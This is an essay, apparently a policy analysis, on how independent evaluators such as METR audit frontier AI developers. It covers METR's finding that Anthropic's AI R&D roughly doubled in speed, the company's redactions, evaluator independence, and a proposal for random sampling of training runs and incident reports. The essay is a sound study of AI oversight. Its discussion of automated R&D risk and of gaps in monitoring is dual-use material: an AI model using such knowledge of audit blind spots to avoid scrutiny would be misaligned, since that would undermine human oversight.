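METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 times when other developers' models are included.

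Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Access to recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The access also let METR compare a public report with a private one. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two, called it more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but omitted how close that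 estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable for both safety and business, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says is open to several interpretations.

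In return, METR had negotiated the rights to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore distinguish a conclusion whose support was redacted from one that has no support.

Anthropic controlled the evidence throughout. Brinsa reports that it could decline individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. In Grossman and Hart's terms, METR had the specific rights it had negotiated, and Anthropic kept the residual rights.

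*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can revoke its authority, and the two organisations are too close. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published findings that Anthropic had reason to dislike. Those findings count against the suspicion that METR would approve whatever it saw, but they don't resolve the concern about authority, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back still has something to lose from a harsh verdict.

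Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) addresses part of the problem by requiring evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and to be financially and operationally independent of it. The Gujarat experiment went further. It stopped plants from choosing their own auditors and sent a second team to repeat some of the work. The closest equivalent for AI audits would be for a public body to appoint the evaluator and give another team the unredacted evidence.

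### Which checks a public body should do itself

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compare nine audit regimes, mostly American, to work out when governments do the auditing themselves. The regimes include those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts, the cybersecurity of nuclear plants and large online platforms. Public bodies are more involved when the information is sensitive, verification is expensive, the risks are poorly understood and failures could badly harm outsiders. Aviation authorities help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body supervises them.

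Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could handle audits of governance and security, along with tests that only query the model. Their comparison describes what governments do and doesn't measure which regimes work best, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. But METR's case fits the argument about sensitive information, because a public body with a duty of confidentiality could read the evidence that Anthropic didn't want its competitors to see.

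Stein and colleagues suggest that such a body might need hundreds of people for AI audits in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US. The EU's unit of 36 could still do useful work. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks, so if the unit spent a quarter of its time on assessments of that size, it could complete about 14 a year, or nearly three for each of five frontier developers. Each would cover only one question, and assessing a company that resisted would take longer.

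The proposals of 2026 are clearer about what auditors should see than about how they should choose what to inspect. In a September passage quoted by SE Gyges, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared the team to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

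Amodei's list covers a good range of subjects, but it sets no inspection probability and reserves no checks for random selection. An embedded team could spend months following its suspicions and never open the records that nobody suspected. The theory suggests adding a simple term to such an agreement that requires the company to give the team a complete index of its training runs, safety tests and incident reports, and lets the team draw a fixed number of them at random to inspect.

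Random draws would also let the team measure how much refusals weaken its findings. If the team reviews 100 randomly chosen incident reports and finds that the company handled every incident properly, it can be 95% confident that the company mishandles fewer than about 3% of incidents. If the company withholds ten of the reports and the other 90 show proper handling, the team can count the ten as failures, which raises the limit to about 16%. The company may have good reasons for each refusal, but it would have to accept a weaker certificate or show the ten reports to someone both sides trust.
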